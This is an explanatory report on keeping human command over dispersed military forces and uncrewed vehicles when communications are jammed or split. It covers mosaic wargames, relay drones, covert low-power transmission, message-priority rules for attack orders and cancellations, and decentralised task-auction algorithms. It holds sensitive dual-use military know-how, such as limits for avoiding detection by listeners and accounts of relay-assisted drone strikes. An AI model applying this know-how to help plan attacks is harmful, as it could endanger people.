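Clark and colleagues offer the most developed plan for keeping people in charge of a divided force. Headquarters usually choose a command structure and then try to build a network to support it. Their alternative, context-centric command, control and communications, gives each commander control of the forces he or she can currently reach. Units that become too hard to reach leave that commander's force. If jamming splits a large force, the force continues as several cells, each with its own commander. Closely related tasks stay within one cell because the cells may be unable to coordinate with each other.

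The commander of a cell may be a junior officer with no planning staff. Clark and colleagues think mission command works badly in that position, because an unaided junior commander may choose poorly or fall back on habits that the enemy can predict. They would provide software to do much of the staff's work:

1. The commander enters the tasks, their priorities and the acceptable risk, with an estimate of the enemy's strength.
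2. The software lists the units in contact, and the commander chooses which of them to make available.
3. Each unit's computer bids for tasks according to its position, speed, condition and equipment.
4. The software assembles the bids into one or more plans.
5. The commander picks a plan, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.

Between updates, units use their own sensors and predictions of each other's movements to avoid interfering with one another. Clark and colleagues admit that units may move, lose contact or be destroyed while the commander is reviewing the plans. They also expect commanders to accept the software's suggestions more readily as its record improves, and they expect the software to eventually issue the orders for a chosen plan.

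This plan is mainly meant to help nearby people decide, and it does little for a machine that no commander can reach. Such a machine would continue its existing task during a temporary loss of contact. But if the task is finished or no longer makes sense, the machine has no cell to join. Clark and colleagues compare the bidding to a ride-sharing app, which works only while drivers and passengers can reach the company's computers.

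### The mosaic wargames

Context-centric command is part of mosaic warfare, a DARPA concept. Mosaic warfare would replace some large, expensive units with many smaller ones that each do only one or two jobs and can be recombined during an operation. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed surface vessels might replace three destroyers. According to OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019), the wargames grew out of a concern that technology gives little advantage unless ideas about how to use it develop at a similar pace. DARPA sponsored the CSBA study, and Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office behind the concept.

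CSBA ran three games set around 2035. In the first, US forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking US allies. In the third, they attacked a network of radars, missiles and air defences in Tanzania and Kenya. One team commanded a conventional force and the other a mosaic force of roughly equal overall capability. The mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells. Each planning cell had a third of the mosaic units and a simple version of the planning software.

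The mosaic cells planned faster and more consistently than the conventional team, and took more actions at once. In the third and hardest game, only the mosaic team achieved its objective. It lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the conventional team's.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. The mosaic team had more people in total, which may have let it plan more actions. Its players quickly accepted the software's plans, but the software modelled the units so simply that the players had little to question. Players who rejected a plan could not write their own and had to change the tasks and try again. The conventional team had no comparable software, and Clark and colleagues concede that the team might have planned faster with a tool to predict how its forces would perform.

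They also counted the ways each force could combine its sensors, command posts and weapons, and expected that having more combinations would confuse an enemy. The mosaic force had far more, which was almost inevitable because it was made of many small, interchangeable parts. The games could not show whether more combinations would confuse an enemy, because the enemy in them followed a script that the organisers adjusted.

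In the third game the difference in the number of actions narrowed, which Clark and colleagues attribute largely to delegation to people. Returning players on the conventional team assumed that subordinate crewed units would work out more of their own tactics, so the team could concentrate on the overall plan. As losses mounted, the team went back to detailed planning, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time for a sixth. This suggests that a force can gain some speed by delegating to people before it gives any decisions to machines, although the comparison was not a controlled test.

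The games provide little evidence about a force that has lost contact. They included enemy jamming, but CSBA assumed that at least one unit in a mosaic force would periodically hear from its commander and that messages could travel from that unit through the mesh network. It also assumed that engineers had solved the problems of supply, planning software and autonomous vehicles. The results therefore concern how quickly a force can plan when its communications mostly work.

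### Edge and hierarchy in the laboratory

Researchers have compared Alberts and Hayes's edge organisation with a conventional hierarchy using a computer game called ELICIT (Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust). Seventeen players use 68 clues to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, where it is and when the attack will come. Each player receives two clues at the start, one after five minutes and one after ten, and nobody can solve the plot alone.

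*Knowledge Sharing as a Contingency in the Design of Counterterrorism Organizations* (Nissen and Leweling, 2010) reports on 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. In the hierarchy, a leader supervised four groups, each responsible for one part of the answer. The edge teams had no appointed leaders or groups. Players could share clues in every session, and in half the sessions they could also send each other "postcards" with their best guesses. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

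| What players could share | Speed, edge | Speed, hierarchy | Accuracy, edge | Accuracy, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues only | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Clues and best guesses | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Overall, the edge teams were significantly faster than the hierarchies but not significantly more accurate. Their speed advantage came entirely from the sessions with postcards, which slowed the hierarchies down. When players could share only clues, the two kinds of team performed almost identically, though that comparison involved only one team of each kind. The significance tests may also overstate how certain the results are, because they used 210 individual answers even though players in the same session worked from the same shared clues.

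A larger experiment found that whether edge teams or hierarchies perform better depends on whether people trust each other. For *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, Powley and Nissen (2009) recruited 136 graduate students who were military officers or government employees. They told some teams that their members were capable and cooperative, and warned others about moles and free-riders. The edge teams that expected cooperation were the fastest and most accurate. Among the warned teams, hierarchies were faster than edge teams and about as accurate. The hierarchies even worked faster with mistrust than with trust, a result that Powley and Nissen thought needed replication.

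Mistrust could matter a great deal when communications are contested. An opponent who sends false messages gives every unit a reason to doubt what it receives, and a loose organisation that depends on sharing information may then suffer more than a rigid one. Neither experiment tested this directly, because the warnings were about fellow players, not an enemy on the network.

Everyone also stayed connected throughout both experiments, and in the larger one the software gave edge players access to more of the shared information than most players in the hierarchy had. The experiments therefore test what happens when connected people can share information freely. They cannot show whether a small group does better by itself after losing contact with everyone else, or whether software should decide for it.

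### Ways to keep a person in contact

Both Russia and Ukraine have flown attack drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them. The video and steering commands travel through the fibre, so radio jamming cannot interrupt them and the control link gives off no radio signal for an enemy to detect. The pilot sees clear video until impact. Navies have long guided torpedoes by wire because radio barely works under water.

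These drones show that heavy jamming does not always force a machine to decide for itself. But the fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and may lead an enemy back to the pilot. Flights of 10 to 20 kilometres are practical, which is enough for much of the fighting near a front line but too short for a boat far out in the Pacific. Fibre also does not ease Goncharuk's shortage of pilots, because each drone still needs someone to fly it.

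A network such as Starlink has thousands of satellites in low orbit, so destroying a few does not disconnect its users. A satellite at 550 kilometres receives about 4,200 times as much power from a given terminal as one with the same antenna at 36,000 kilometres, so the terminal can transmit with less power. It also aims most of that power upwards, away from receivers on the ground.

This is a good reply to the claim that an enemy will cut all long-range links, but a weaker one to the worry about detection, because aircraft or satellites may still pick up the terminal's signal. A constellation can also fail as a whole, as Starlink did in August 2025, because its satellites share software, ground stations and an owner.

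Clark and colleagues propose mesh networks that use different kinds of radio, so that messages can take another path if an enemy jams one kind. Marine Corps Gazette's *The Second Battle* (2021) discusses the same idea, along with sensors that could restore wider contact or let a local group find and attack targets by itself. If three links each fail 30 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, all three fail at once only 2.7 per cent of the time.

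However, links often fail for related reasons. An order to stop transmitting silences all three radios at once, and an enemy attacking one link will probably attack the others. Different radios also need equipment to translate between them, and if a single aircraft carries it, losing that aircraft may break several paths at once.

Navies already send orders to submerged submarines by one-way broadcast, using very low radio frequencies that penetrate some distance into seawater. The submarine receives short text messages and does not need to answer. A surface ship or uncrewed boat keeping radio silence could receive orders the same way on other frequencies.

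A broadcaster far from the enemy can transmit at much higher power than a hidden unit can, but a jammer close to the receiver still has an advantage. If an aircraft transmits 1 kilowatt from 300 kilometres away, a jammer 30 kilometres from the receiver needs only 10 watts for its signal to arrive equally strong, assuming free space and similar antennas. Spreading a slow text message over a wide band can raise the power the jammer needs about 10,000-fold, to 100 kilowatts, so short orders can get through jamming that would block video.

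One-way broadcasts are the best answer to the claim that approval from headquarters must come too late. Headquarters can approve an attack, change a target list or recall a boat without making the boat transmit. But because the boat cannot report back, an order to attack a ship at a certain position may arrive after that ship has left and a ferry has taken its place. A person or machine on the boat still has to judge whether the order fits the situation.

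The designers also have to decide what a boat should do when it hears nothing from headquarters. If the boat may continue until it hears an order to stop, an enemy who jams the broadcast prevents headquarters from stopping it. If it may continue only while it keeps hearing fresh permission, the same jamming can halt the mission.

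## What an uncrewed relay must decide for itself

A relay can keep a forward unit in touch with a person farther back without either sending a strong signal. But it has to be in the right place to do this, and its operator may be out of contact when the units it serves move or its battery runs low. Its software then has to position it, choose its links and decide what to do with the messages it carries. Most relays carry no weapons, and US policy on autonomous weapons exempts unarmed platforms, but some of these decisions still affect who gets attacked.

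### What relays save and what they cost

Because received power in free space falls with the square of the distance, replacing one long hop that needed power P with k equal hops gives:

power of each hop = P / k²

total power of all k transmitters = P / k

If two ships are 40 kilometres apart with three drones spaced evenly between them, each of the four hops is 10 kilometres long and needs a sixteenth of the power of a direct link. An interceptor that could detect the direct signal from 40 kilometres away would have to come within 10 kilometres of one of the weaker transmitters. The saving is usually larger over land. *Multi-Hop Routing in Covert Wireless Networks* (Sheikholeslami, Ghaderi and colleagues, 2018) assumes that received power is proportional to 1/dᵅ, where d is distance and α is 2 in free space and higher near the ground, so each of k equal hops needs 1/kᵅ of the power of a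 direct link.

But the chain has four transmitters instead of one, and some of them may be closer to the enemy. A listener 5 kilometres to one side of the last drone would be about 30 kilometres from the sending ship. If all four transmitters operate at once and radiate equally in all directions, that listener receives about three times as much power from the chain as it would from the ship's direct signal. The chain therefore makes the communication as a whole easier to detect, even though the ship itself is harder to find.

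Kong, Moore and Dagefu (2026) of the US Army Research Laboratory simulated 36 radios with enemy listeners scattered at random in *Covert Multi-Hop Communications for Heterogeneous Networks With Multiple Wardens*. When every transmitter used the same power, a three-hop route was much harder to detect than a five-hop one. That comparison leaves out the main benefit of short hops, that each can use less power. When software chose the power and route together, it used more hops for faster links and fewer when there were more listeners.

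Relays are also attractive targets. The US Marine officer Kerg, in *The Loitering Relay*, warns that they are easy to detect and that shooting down a large relay drone costs much less than the drone itself. He would launch many cheap relays from tubes, so that an enemy struggles to track and attack them all. Patterson (2019), in *Bridging the Gap*, prefers to start with the US Air Force's high-flying U-2 and Global Hawk aircraft, as a backup for satellites. He wants them to form a mesh instead of a hierarchy. But a mesh of a few expensive aircraft has few alternative routes, so Kerg's approach is better suited to an enemy who can shoot relays down.

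### Where to stand

To choose a position, the software needs the locations of the units it serves, a map of the terrain and a reliable fix on the relay's own location. A single relay between two units works best at the midpoint. If it is 10 kilometres from one unit and 30 from the other, the longer hop needs 2.25 times as much power as a 20-kilometre hop from the midpoint.

A relay's range also depends on its height. For most frequencies that carry data quickly, the distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres. Two boats with antennas 4 metres above the water therefore lose contact at about 16 kilometres, while a drone at 300 metres could reach either of them from almost 80 kilometres away. A relay boat adds less range than a relay aircraft, but it can usually stay out for longer. Greater height also exposes the relay to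 more enemy receivers.

Covering a whole area takes many relays. In *Conceptualization and Analysis of Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles as Communications Relays*, Ong (2022) used a model to calculate relay ranges of about 5.5 kilometres at 2.4 GHz and 2.6 kilometres at 5 GHz, within US civilian power limits. Ong estimated from these ranges that covering 50 by 50 kilometres would need 23 aerostats (moored balloons), plus 24 drones for faster links, but cautions that terrain and interference may shorten the ranges.

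If the units stop reporting, the software has to estimate where they have gone. Holding the last good position makes sense for a few minutes, but if the ships have turned, the relay serves an empty stretch of sea. Searching for them uses energy and may break links that still work. Planners can reduce the uncertainty by setting meeting places and times before departure.

Spoofed satellite navigation is harder to deal with, because the relay may be kilometres out of place while its records show it on station. The relay can check its position against the strength and direction of its neighbours' signals, but only if they are transmitting.

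### Whom to link

A relay also has to choose which radios within range to stay in contact with. Engineers often measure how well connected a network is by its algebraic connectivity, or Fiedler value. This is zero if the network has split and above zero if every node can reach every other, directly or through relays. *Optimal Multi-Robot Communication-Aware Trajectory Planning by Constraining the Fiedler Value* (2024) relates this value to the network's worst bottleneck, which limits how fast data can get from one side to the other.

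Software calculates the value as the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes have links. For four nodes, there is a way to do it by hand:

1. Give each node a number, so that the four numbers add up to zero but are not all zero.
2. For each link, square the difference between the numbers at its two ends, and add up the results.
3. Divide this total by the sum of the squares of the four numbers.

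The algebraic connectivity is the smallest answer that any choice of numbers can give. For a chain, the numbers 1, 0.414, −0.414 and −1 give the smallest answer. The squared differences add up to 1.372 and the squares of the numbers to 2.343, so the chain's algebraic connectivity is 1.372 / 2.343 = 0.586. Linking the two ends turns the chain into a ring, for which 1, 0, −1 and 0 give the smallest answer, 4 / 2 = 2. If every pair has a link, any choice of numbers gives 4.

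| Arrangement of four nodes | Links | Algebraic connectivity | Single losses that split the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 0.586 | Any link, or either middle node |
| Star, with one hub | 3 | 1 | Any link, or the hub |
| Ring | 4 | 2 | None |
| Ring plus one diagonal | 5 | 2 | None |
| Every pair linked | 6 | 4 | None |

Each added link increases emissions. If both ends of every link send a short status signal once a minute, the chain produces 6 signals a minute, the ring 8 and the fully linked network 12. Added links may also be longer and need more power. When four nodes are equally spaced in a straight line, the link that closes the ring is three times as long as the others and needs nine times the power. The extra signals and power may be worthwhile for a network that can survive any single loss. The fifth link is harder to justify because it adds two more signals a minute and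 leaves the score at 2.

Algebraic connectivity can also mislead, because a star-shaped network scores higher than a chain even though losing its hub isolates all the other nodes. Panerati, Ramtoula and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralized Connectivity Control in Quadcopters*, therefore add a second rule, under which each drone looks for nodes two hops away that it can reach by only a few routes and moves towards them. A third rule keeps the drones spread out. *Connectivity Maintenance and Recovery for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) counts two robots as linked whenever they are within a set distance, but near a jammer two drones a kilometre apart may be unable to receive each other's signals.

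No relay can observe the whole network directly. In Panerati and colleagues' method, each drone repeatedly exchanges estimates with its neighbours until they settle, and periodically needs information from the entire team. *Decentralized Connectivity-Preserving Deployment of Large-Scale Robot Swarms* (2018) warns that lost messages make an accurate estimate difficult, and that such methods settle too slowly for large teams. A relay may therefore judge a network to be well connected when it is already breaking up. The exchanges also add transmissions, which a force trying to stay hidden would rather avoid.

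### When and how strongly to transmit

To set its power, a relay needs information on the link quality, the required data rate and where enemy receivers might be. For each possible hop, Kong and colleagues' software calculates the lowest power that gives the required data rate on each of three frequency bands, and picks the band that exposes the signal least. It then finds the route with the lowest total exposure.

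Sheikholeslami and colleagues set a limit for the network as a whole. When all the relays use the same secret code, the transmissions stay hidden if:

Σ P / (N × dᵅ) ≤ γ

P is the power of one transmitter, d is its distance from one listener, and N is the noise at that listener. The sum covers every pairing of a transmitter with a listener. The limit γ shrinks as the transmission gets longer, in line with the square-root law. The relays in effect share one allowance, so a relay that raises its power leaves less for the others. A relay that loses contact with the others cannot determine how much of the allowance they are using.

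Both methods require knowing where enemy listeners are, or at least how strong the signal reaching them is, but a passive receiver gives no sign that it is there. Sheikholeslami and colleagues suggest working from the shortest distance at which a listener might be. This is safe but restrictive, since halving the assumed distance to every listener cuts the permitted power to a quarter in free space. *Energy-Efficient UAV Covert Communications via Metaheuristic Optimization* (2026) adds the drone's limited battery to the problem and searches for flight paths and power settings that allow for uncertainty about where the listeners are. If the permitted power is too low to reach any friendly receiver, the relay has to wait, move closer or risk detection. A commander can decide beforehand how much risk each kind of message justifies.

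An enemy may detect the relay despite these precautions. *Covertness Recovery in Multi-RAT UAV Swarms Under Post-Detection Threat Escalation* (2026) considers how a swarm could hide again after detection. The drones can send to different receivers, adjust their power and bandwidth, and move waiting messages to another kind of radio. But the method assumes one network controller makes these choices for the whole swarm, so a drone that cannot reach the controller needs a simpler rule of its own, such as going silent for ten minutes and then trying another band.

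### What to send first and what to keep

When a link fails, a relay can keep messages and send them once the link returns, a method called store-and-forward. The restored link may not last long. One minute at 10 kbit/s carries 75 kilobytes, enough for several hundred short texts but less than half of a 200-kilobyte photograph. If the photograph is first in the queue, it takes up the whole minute and no other message gets through.

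To put messages in a sensible order, the software needs the urgency, size, destination and expiry time of each one, and a way to tell whether a later message has replaced it. In the US military, senders mark their messages as routine, priority, immediate or flash. But a sender cannot know what else will be in the relay's queue and has a reason to rate their own message highly. The software still has to choose between messages with the same marking, with no information about how long the link will last.

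Suppose a headquarters sends an armed boat a 50-kilobyte message with the position and images of a ship to attack. Ten minutes later an analyst recognises the ship as a ferry, and the headquarters sends a 200-byte cancellation. The relay has lost contact with the boat, so it stores both messages. When the link returns, the relay sends them in order of arrival. The target data takes 40 seconds, and then the link fails again before the relay can send the cancellation, which would have taken less than a fifth of a second. The boat now has an order to attack and no indication that headquarters has withdrawn it.

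The relay carried no weapon and did not choose the target, but the order in which it sent the messages affected the outcome. Setting message priority is therefore a form of delegated authority. Whoever writes the sorting rule has some control over the attack, perhaps without realising it, so commanders should approve the rule instead of leaving it to network engineers.

Sending cancellations first is a better rule, but a cancellation may then reach the boat before the order it cancels. If the boat's software discards the cancellation because it refers to an unknown order, the boat may still act on the order when it arrives. Either the boat has to keep a record of cancellations or the relay has to delete the cancelled order. To match the two messages, the relay must be able to read at least a label on each, and anyone who captures the relay may be able to read the labels too. The relay also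 needs proof that the cancellation is genuine, since an enemy could otherwise forge cancellations to stop attacks.

Reports of friendly positions need similar care. In *Bridging Operational and Strategic Communications*, Menjivar (2012) recalls that poor communications during the 2003 invasion of Iraq led his artillery battery to drive past the division's forward line. When the battery then responded to a fire mission, it pointed its weapons at friendly positions. A relay could contribute to a similar error by delivering a request for fire before an update on friendly positions.

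Some messages become dangerous with age. For example, a report of a ship's position can be off by about 18 kilometres after half an hour if the ship is moving at 20 knots. If the sender sets an expiry time, the relay can delete the message when that time passes, provided its clock is right. Without an expiry time, the relay must decide for itself whether to keep the message, and it may deliver stale data or delete something useful.

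A relay can also give copies of a message to several other relays, which improves the chance that one will get through. This requires more transmissions and leaves more copies for an enemy to capture. If the message is an order, a cancellation may have to reach every copy.

### When to leave and what to erase

A drone that can fly for an hour and takes 15 minutes to travel each way can spend 30 minutes on station. If it then needs 30 minutes to recharge, a force needs three such drones to keep one on station at all times.

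To decide when to leave, the software needs data on how much energy the flight home will take, whether a replacement is coming and whether the network has another route for its messages. If the relay has received no message about a replacement, it can leave on time and perhaps split the network, or stay until its battery runs out. It may be acceptable to lose a cheap drone to relay a request to evacuate casualties, but not to relay routine weather reports. Flying home is also risky, because an enemy may follow the drone to the unit that launched it.

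A captured relay may contain secret keys, undelivered messages and a record of which units it has contacted. Electronics can survive a crash well enough for an enemy to study them. UNIAN's *Дістають на 175 км углиб тилу*, a Ukrainian news report, describes Chinese-made radio modems found in the wreckage of Russian drones.

The relay's software can only infer capture from signs such as an opened casing, a hard landing, a position outside the permitted area or a long silence. Bad weather or jamming can also cause some of these. A relay that erases its keys too early cannot rejoin the network even if it is undamaged, so an enemy could disable relays by jamming them until they erase their keys. If the relay waits too long, the enemy may be able to read its messages or impersonate it.

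Designers can reduce the damage by giving the relay less to erase. It can carry messages it has no key to decrypt and use radio keys that expire within hours. If each hop has its own key, capturing one relay exposes fewer links. According to Sheikholeslami and colleagues, separate keys also make the network harder to detect because they prevent a listener from combining identical coded signals from several relays.

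### Relays in combat and on trial

Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine are recent evidence that relay chains can work in combat. In February 2026, SpaceX blocked unauthorised Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using, and Russia then fitted more of its long-range drones with mesh radios. The Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* describes a strike on a Kyiv business centre, which Russian forces publicised on 29 September. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, a second drone circled nearly 3 kilometres above the site, relaying signals for the attacking drone and filming the attack. The link carried live video despite electronic warfare systems across the city.

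A well-built relay chain can reach 150 to 175 kilometres, about twice the distance in 2025, according to a Ukrainian estimate reported by UNIAN, which cites Euronews and the specialist site Calibre Defence. The most common modem transmits at 20 watts and costs $7,000 to $9,000. Some relays are on the ground, and President Zelensky said in June 2026 that Ukraine knew of four in Belarus, according to Channel 24's *Від Білорусі до Києва*. UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones* reports that Russia fits these smaller drones with both a mesh modem and an analogue video transmitter, which serves as a decoy for Ukrainian jamming crews.

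These networks exist mainly to let a distant pilot see the target and steer. They are stronger evidence that relays can keep a person in control under heavy jamming than that a relay can operate without its operator, because it is unclear how much software, rather than pilots, determines the relay drones' positions. Their 20-watt radios are also designed more to overcome jamming than to avoid detection.

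Published trials of self-positioning networks are much smaller. Panerati and colleagues tested their software on three quadcopters over a 300-metre-square field on Lanzarote for about 350 seconds. Pilots flew the drones by hand while the software exchanged the messages it would need to position them. In every cycle, each drone heard from at least one of the other two, though it should have heard from both. The trial showed that the drones could exchange the necessary information, but did not test whether they could hold a network together by moving themselves. Menjivar had earlier tested a mesh radio on a hand-launched Raven drone. The radio improved voice links and allowed data transfer where communications were poor, without interfering with the drone's surveillance work.

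The US programme closest to the needs of a dispersed fleet is Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT). It is the networking part of Replicator, a Pentagon initiative to field thousands of uncrewed systems to counter China. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked for jam-resistant mesh networks, with a focus on naval operations in the Pacific. Defense Daily reports that the unit preferred systems that could join and leave the network automatically. The unit received 130 proposals from 119 companies and chose Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI to build prototypes, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*. The November 2024 announcement gave neither contract values nor a timetable (Breaking Defense, 2024). The number of bidders is evidence of commercial interest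 but only weak evidence of performance.

Later contracts cover other parts of the problem. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Somewear Labs selected to improve resilient communications for Pentagon uncrewed systems* reports a 2026 award for software that moves mission data to another network as a link degrades. ExecutiveBiz's *Nokia, Skydweller, Tangram Flex Book Air Force Contract* reports that the US Air Force is also paying for a demonstration of a 5G network aboard a solar-powered uncrewed aircraft, which will continue through 2027.

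Relays at sea have mostly had simpler jobs. Wave-powered surface vehicles, for example, can pass data from underwater instruments to satellites. They are slow, but the instruments are fixed, so the vehicles do not have to keep up with warships or find them again after they have moved in radio silence.

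## Sharing out tasks when the network splits

Relays cannot always keep a network connected, and when it splits, the machines in each group still have work to do. A team of uncrewed boats searching an area of sea has to agree on which boat does which task, what the team has seen and which tasks are finished.

When groups meet again after a split, they can easily merge some of these records. A list of finished areas only grows, so the groups can keep every entry from both lists. They can combine sightings in the same way, but two boats may have reported the same ship at different times, in which case the merged picture shows two ships. Assignments are harder to merge. If each group has sent a boat to the same area, one boat has wasted a journey, and the area next to it may have had no boat.

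### Wait or act

In 2002, the computer scientists Gilbert and Lynch proved in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* that no design can avoid this problem completely. They were writing about websites that keep the same data on several computers. Such a system is consistent if, once someone has recorded a change, every later query to any of the computers returns that change or a newer one. It is available if every request to a working computer eventually gets a response. Eric Brewer of the University of California, Berkeley, had conjectured in 2000 that a system cannot guarantee both when its network may split.

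The proof is short. Applied to boats instead of websites, it runs as follows:

1. The network splits into two groups, and every message between them is lost.
2. A boat in the first group claims area 4. To stay available, the group has to accept the claim without waiting for the second group.
3. Later, a boat in the second group asks whether area 4 is free. To stay available, its group has to answer.
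4. The second group has received exactly the messages it would have received if nobody had claimed the area. It therefore gives the same answer, that area 4 is free, which is wrong.

When the network splits, one group cannot get information held only by the other, and better software cannot fix this. The designer can make the group refuse requests for that information until contact returns, or let it answer from its own records and risk being wrong. A team of vehicles must therefore either wait and lose time, or act and risk conflicting with what the other group is doing.

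Clocks help a little, because a computer without one cannot tell a lost message from a late one. If every message that gets through does so within a known time, a computer with a clock can wait long enough for a reply and then treat the message as lost. Gilbert and Lynch show that such a system can be built to give inconsistent answers only when some messages are lost. They also describe a method that limits how long the inconsistency lasts after a split ends, in which a central computer numbers each change and keeps resending it until every other computer has acknowledged it. At sea, an enemy might sink the ship carrying the central computer, and the repeated messages would give the enemy more signals to detect.

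Planners can also reduce how much a team has to agree on. If each boat has a fixed area for the whole mission, a split causes no conflict, but nobody covers for a boat that sinks. Alternatively, a boat's claim to an area can expire at, say, 14:00 unless the boat renews it by radio. Other boats can take over after 14:00 without duplicating its work, as long as their clocks are synchronized and the first boat stops. But a boat that has merely lost contact must also stop, even if it is halfway through its search.

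### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, describe a way for vehicles to share out tasks by auction without an auctioneer. Each vehicle builds a bundle, which is the list of tasks it plans to do. It also keeps a table of the highest bid it has on record for each task, who made that bid, and how recent its information about every other vehicle is. The method has four steps:

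1. **Bidding.** The vehicle calculates how much each task would add to its total score, given the tasks already in its bundle. Among the tasks for which it can beat the highest recorded bid, it adds the one worth most. It continues until its bundle is full or it cannot outbid anyone.
2. **Exchange.** The vehicle sends its table to the neighbours it can reach.
3. **Conflict resolution.** If two vehicles claim the same task, the higher bid wins. If their tables disagree about a third vehicle, the more recent information counts. A vehicle that loses a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids as if it would be doing the lost task.
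4. **Repetition.** The vehicles bid again, and stop when the tables no longer change.

If the network stays connected, the vehicles settle on a plan in which no two claim the same task. They reach this plan in at most as many rounds as the number of tasks multiplied by the number of hops between the two vehicles farthest apart in the network. The plan's total score is at least half the best possible.

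This guarantee also requires that a task never add more score to a long bundle than it would to a shorter version of the same bundle, and that the vehicles calculate their scores from accurate information. If their information differs, they can still reach a plan without conflicts, but it may be a poor one.

An example with two vehicles and one task each shows why the guarantee is only half the best possible score. Suppose the first vehicle scores 10 for task 1 and 9 for task 2, while the second scores 9 for task 1 and nothing for task 2. The first vehicle wins task 1 with its bid of 10, which leaves the second with nothing useful to do. Swapping the tasks would have scored 18. Accepting the highest bid can rule out at most two assignments in the best plan, one that gives the winner the other task and one that gives the other vehicle the task just won. Neither is worth more than the winning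 bid, so the best plan cannot score more than twice as much.

The first condition fails when tasks depend on each other. For example, photographing a submarine may be worthless unless another vehicle has located it. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues) extends the algorithm to tasks whose value depends on other assignments or on timing. Vehicles can bid pessimistically, only after another vehicle has taken the related task, or optimistically, on the assumption that one will. After a split, pessimistic bidding may leave useful work undone, while optimistic bidding may leave a vehicle waiting for a partner that never arrives.

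Adding new tasks also takes time. The original algorithm has to discard all existing assignments and restart the auction, whereas a later version resets only some of them. The later version's auction is therefore shorter and more likely to finish before an intermittent link fails.

### Three vehicles and four areas

Suppose boats A, B and C have to search four areas. The scores below reflect how close each boat is to each area and how good its sensors are. A boat can take up to two areas, and its score for the second is halved because it gets there later.

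| Boat | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 18 | 12 |

While all three are in contact, the auction takes two rounds of bidding. In the first round, A bids 20 for area 1 and 6 for area 2, half its full value of 12. B bids 16 for area 3 and 7 for area 2. C bids 18 for area 3 and 6 for area 4. They then exchange tables, which show that C has outbid B for area 3. B also drops area 2, even though its bid of 7 was the highest, because it had halved that bid on the basis that it would search area 2 second. In the second round, B can search area 2 first and bids the full 14.

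The final plan gives area 1 to A, area 2 to B, and areas 3 and 4 to C, for a total of 20 + 14 + 18 + 6 = 58. No other plan scores more, so the auction did better here than its guarantee requires.

Now suppose A and B stop hearing from C just after the three boats have agreed on the plan. C may have sunk, or it may be working normally behind a headland. If A and B treat it as lost, they hold a new auction for its areas. B wins area 3 with a bid of 8, and A takes area 4 for 2. The result depends on what has really happened to C:

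| What A and B do | C is still working | C has sunk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the old plan | Each area gets one search | Nobody searches areas 3 and 4 |
| Take over C's areas | Areas 3 and 4 get two searches | Each area gets one search |

Taking over C's search gains 10 points if C has sunk and nothing if it hasn't. If A and B could use the time for other work worth 4 points, they should take over only if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that C has sunk. Their software cannot measure that chance directly, so before they depart a commander can set how long they should wait before taking over, based on how long C should need for its search and how often its radio usually fails. If C is still silent well after it should have finished and come back into range, it is more likely to have sunk.

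If C reappears before another boat has reached area 3 or 4, its bids of 18 and 6 beat B's 8 and A's 2, and the old plan returns. But if B is already halfway through area 3, those bids are out of date, and C could win the area while B is still searching it. The boats should therefore recalculate their scores from their current positions before comparing bids. They also need a separate record of finished areas that overrides any bid, or C may win an area that B has already searched.

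If both boats have finished searching area 3, no repair can recover the lost time, but the second search has some value. If each search has an independent 70 per cent chance of finding an object, two searches together have a 91 per cent chance.

### Actions that no later message can undo

When contact returns, software can reverse an assignment, but it cannot undo a missile launch, a decoy release or a transmission that has revealed a boat's position. Suppose two groups that have lost contact each have one missile left, and the same patrol boat is at the top of both their target lists. If both fire, they waste a missile that could have stopped a second vessel. If each leaves the patrol boat to the other, it escapes. Both errors are possible even if the target information is accurate, and it may well be out of date.

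The bundle algorithm assigns searches and missile launches in the same way unless its designers add a distinction. A boat that has lost contact receives no changes to its table, so a table that has stopped changing does not prove that the team agrees. Planners could allow boats to take over each other's searches during a split but give only one boat the right to fire at a particular target, although nobody would then fire at that target if the boat sank.

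Waiting is sometimes worse than duplicating an action, even one that cannot be reversed. If a missile is approaching two warships that have lost contact with each other, it is better for both to fire interceptors than for neither to fire.

### DARPA's CODE programme

The best-known US attempt to build such a team was DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) reports that the agency asked companies for proposals in April 2014. At the time, most uncrewed aircraft needed a pilot and a sensor operator in continuous control, with analysts supporting them. DARPA's *CODE* describes the aim as software for existing aircraft that would let one person supervise a team. The aircraft would recommend joint actions, and the supervisor would approve or reject them.

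The link back to the human commander would be narrow. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, told Kelsey Atherton of the defence news site C4ISRNET that CODE's specifications allowed developers no more than 50 kbit/s for it. Scharre thought this could in principle carry a snapshot of a military object every two seconds, which would limit each snapshot to 12.5 kilobytes. If six aircraft shared the link equally, each could send one every 12 seconds.

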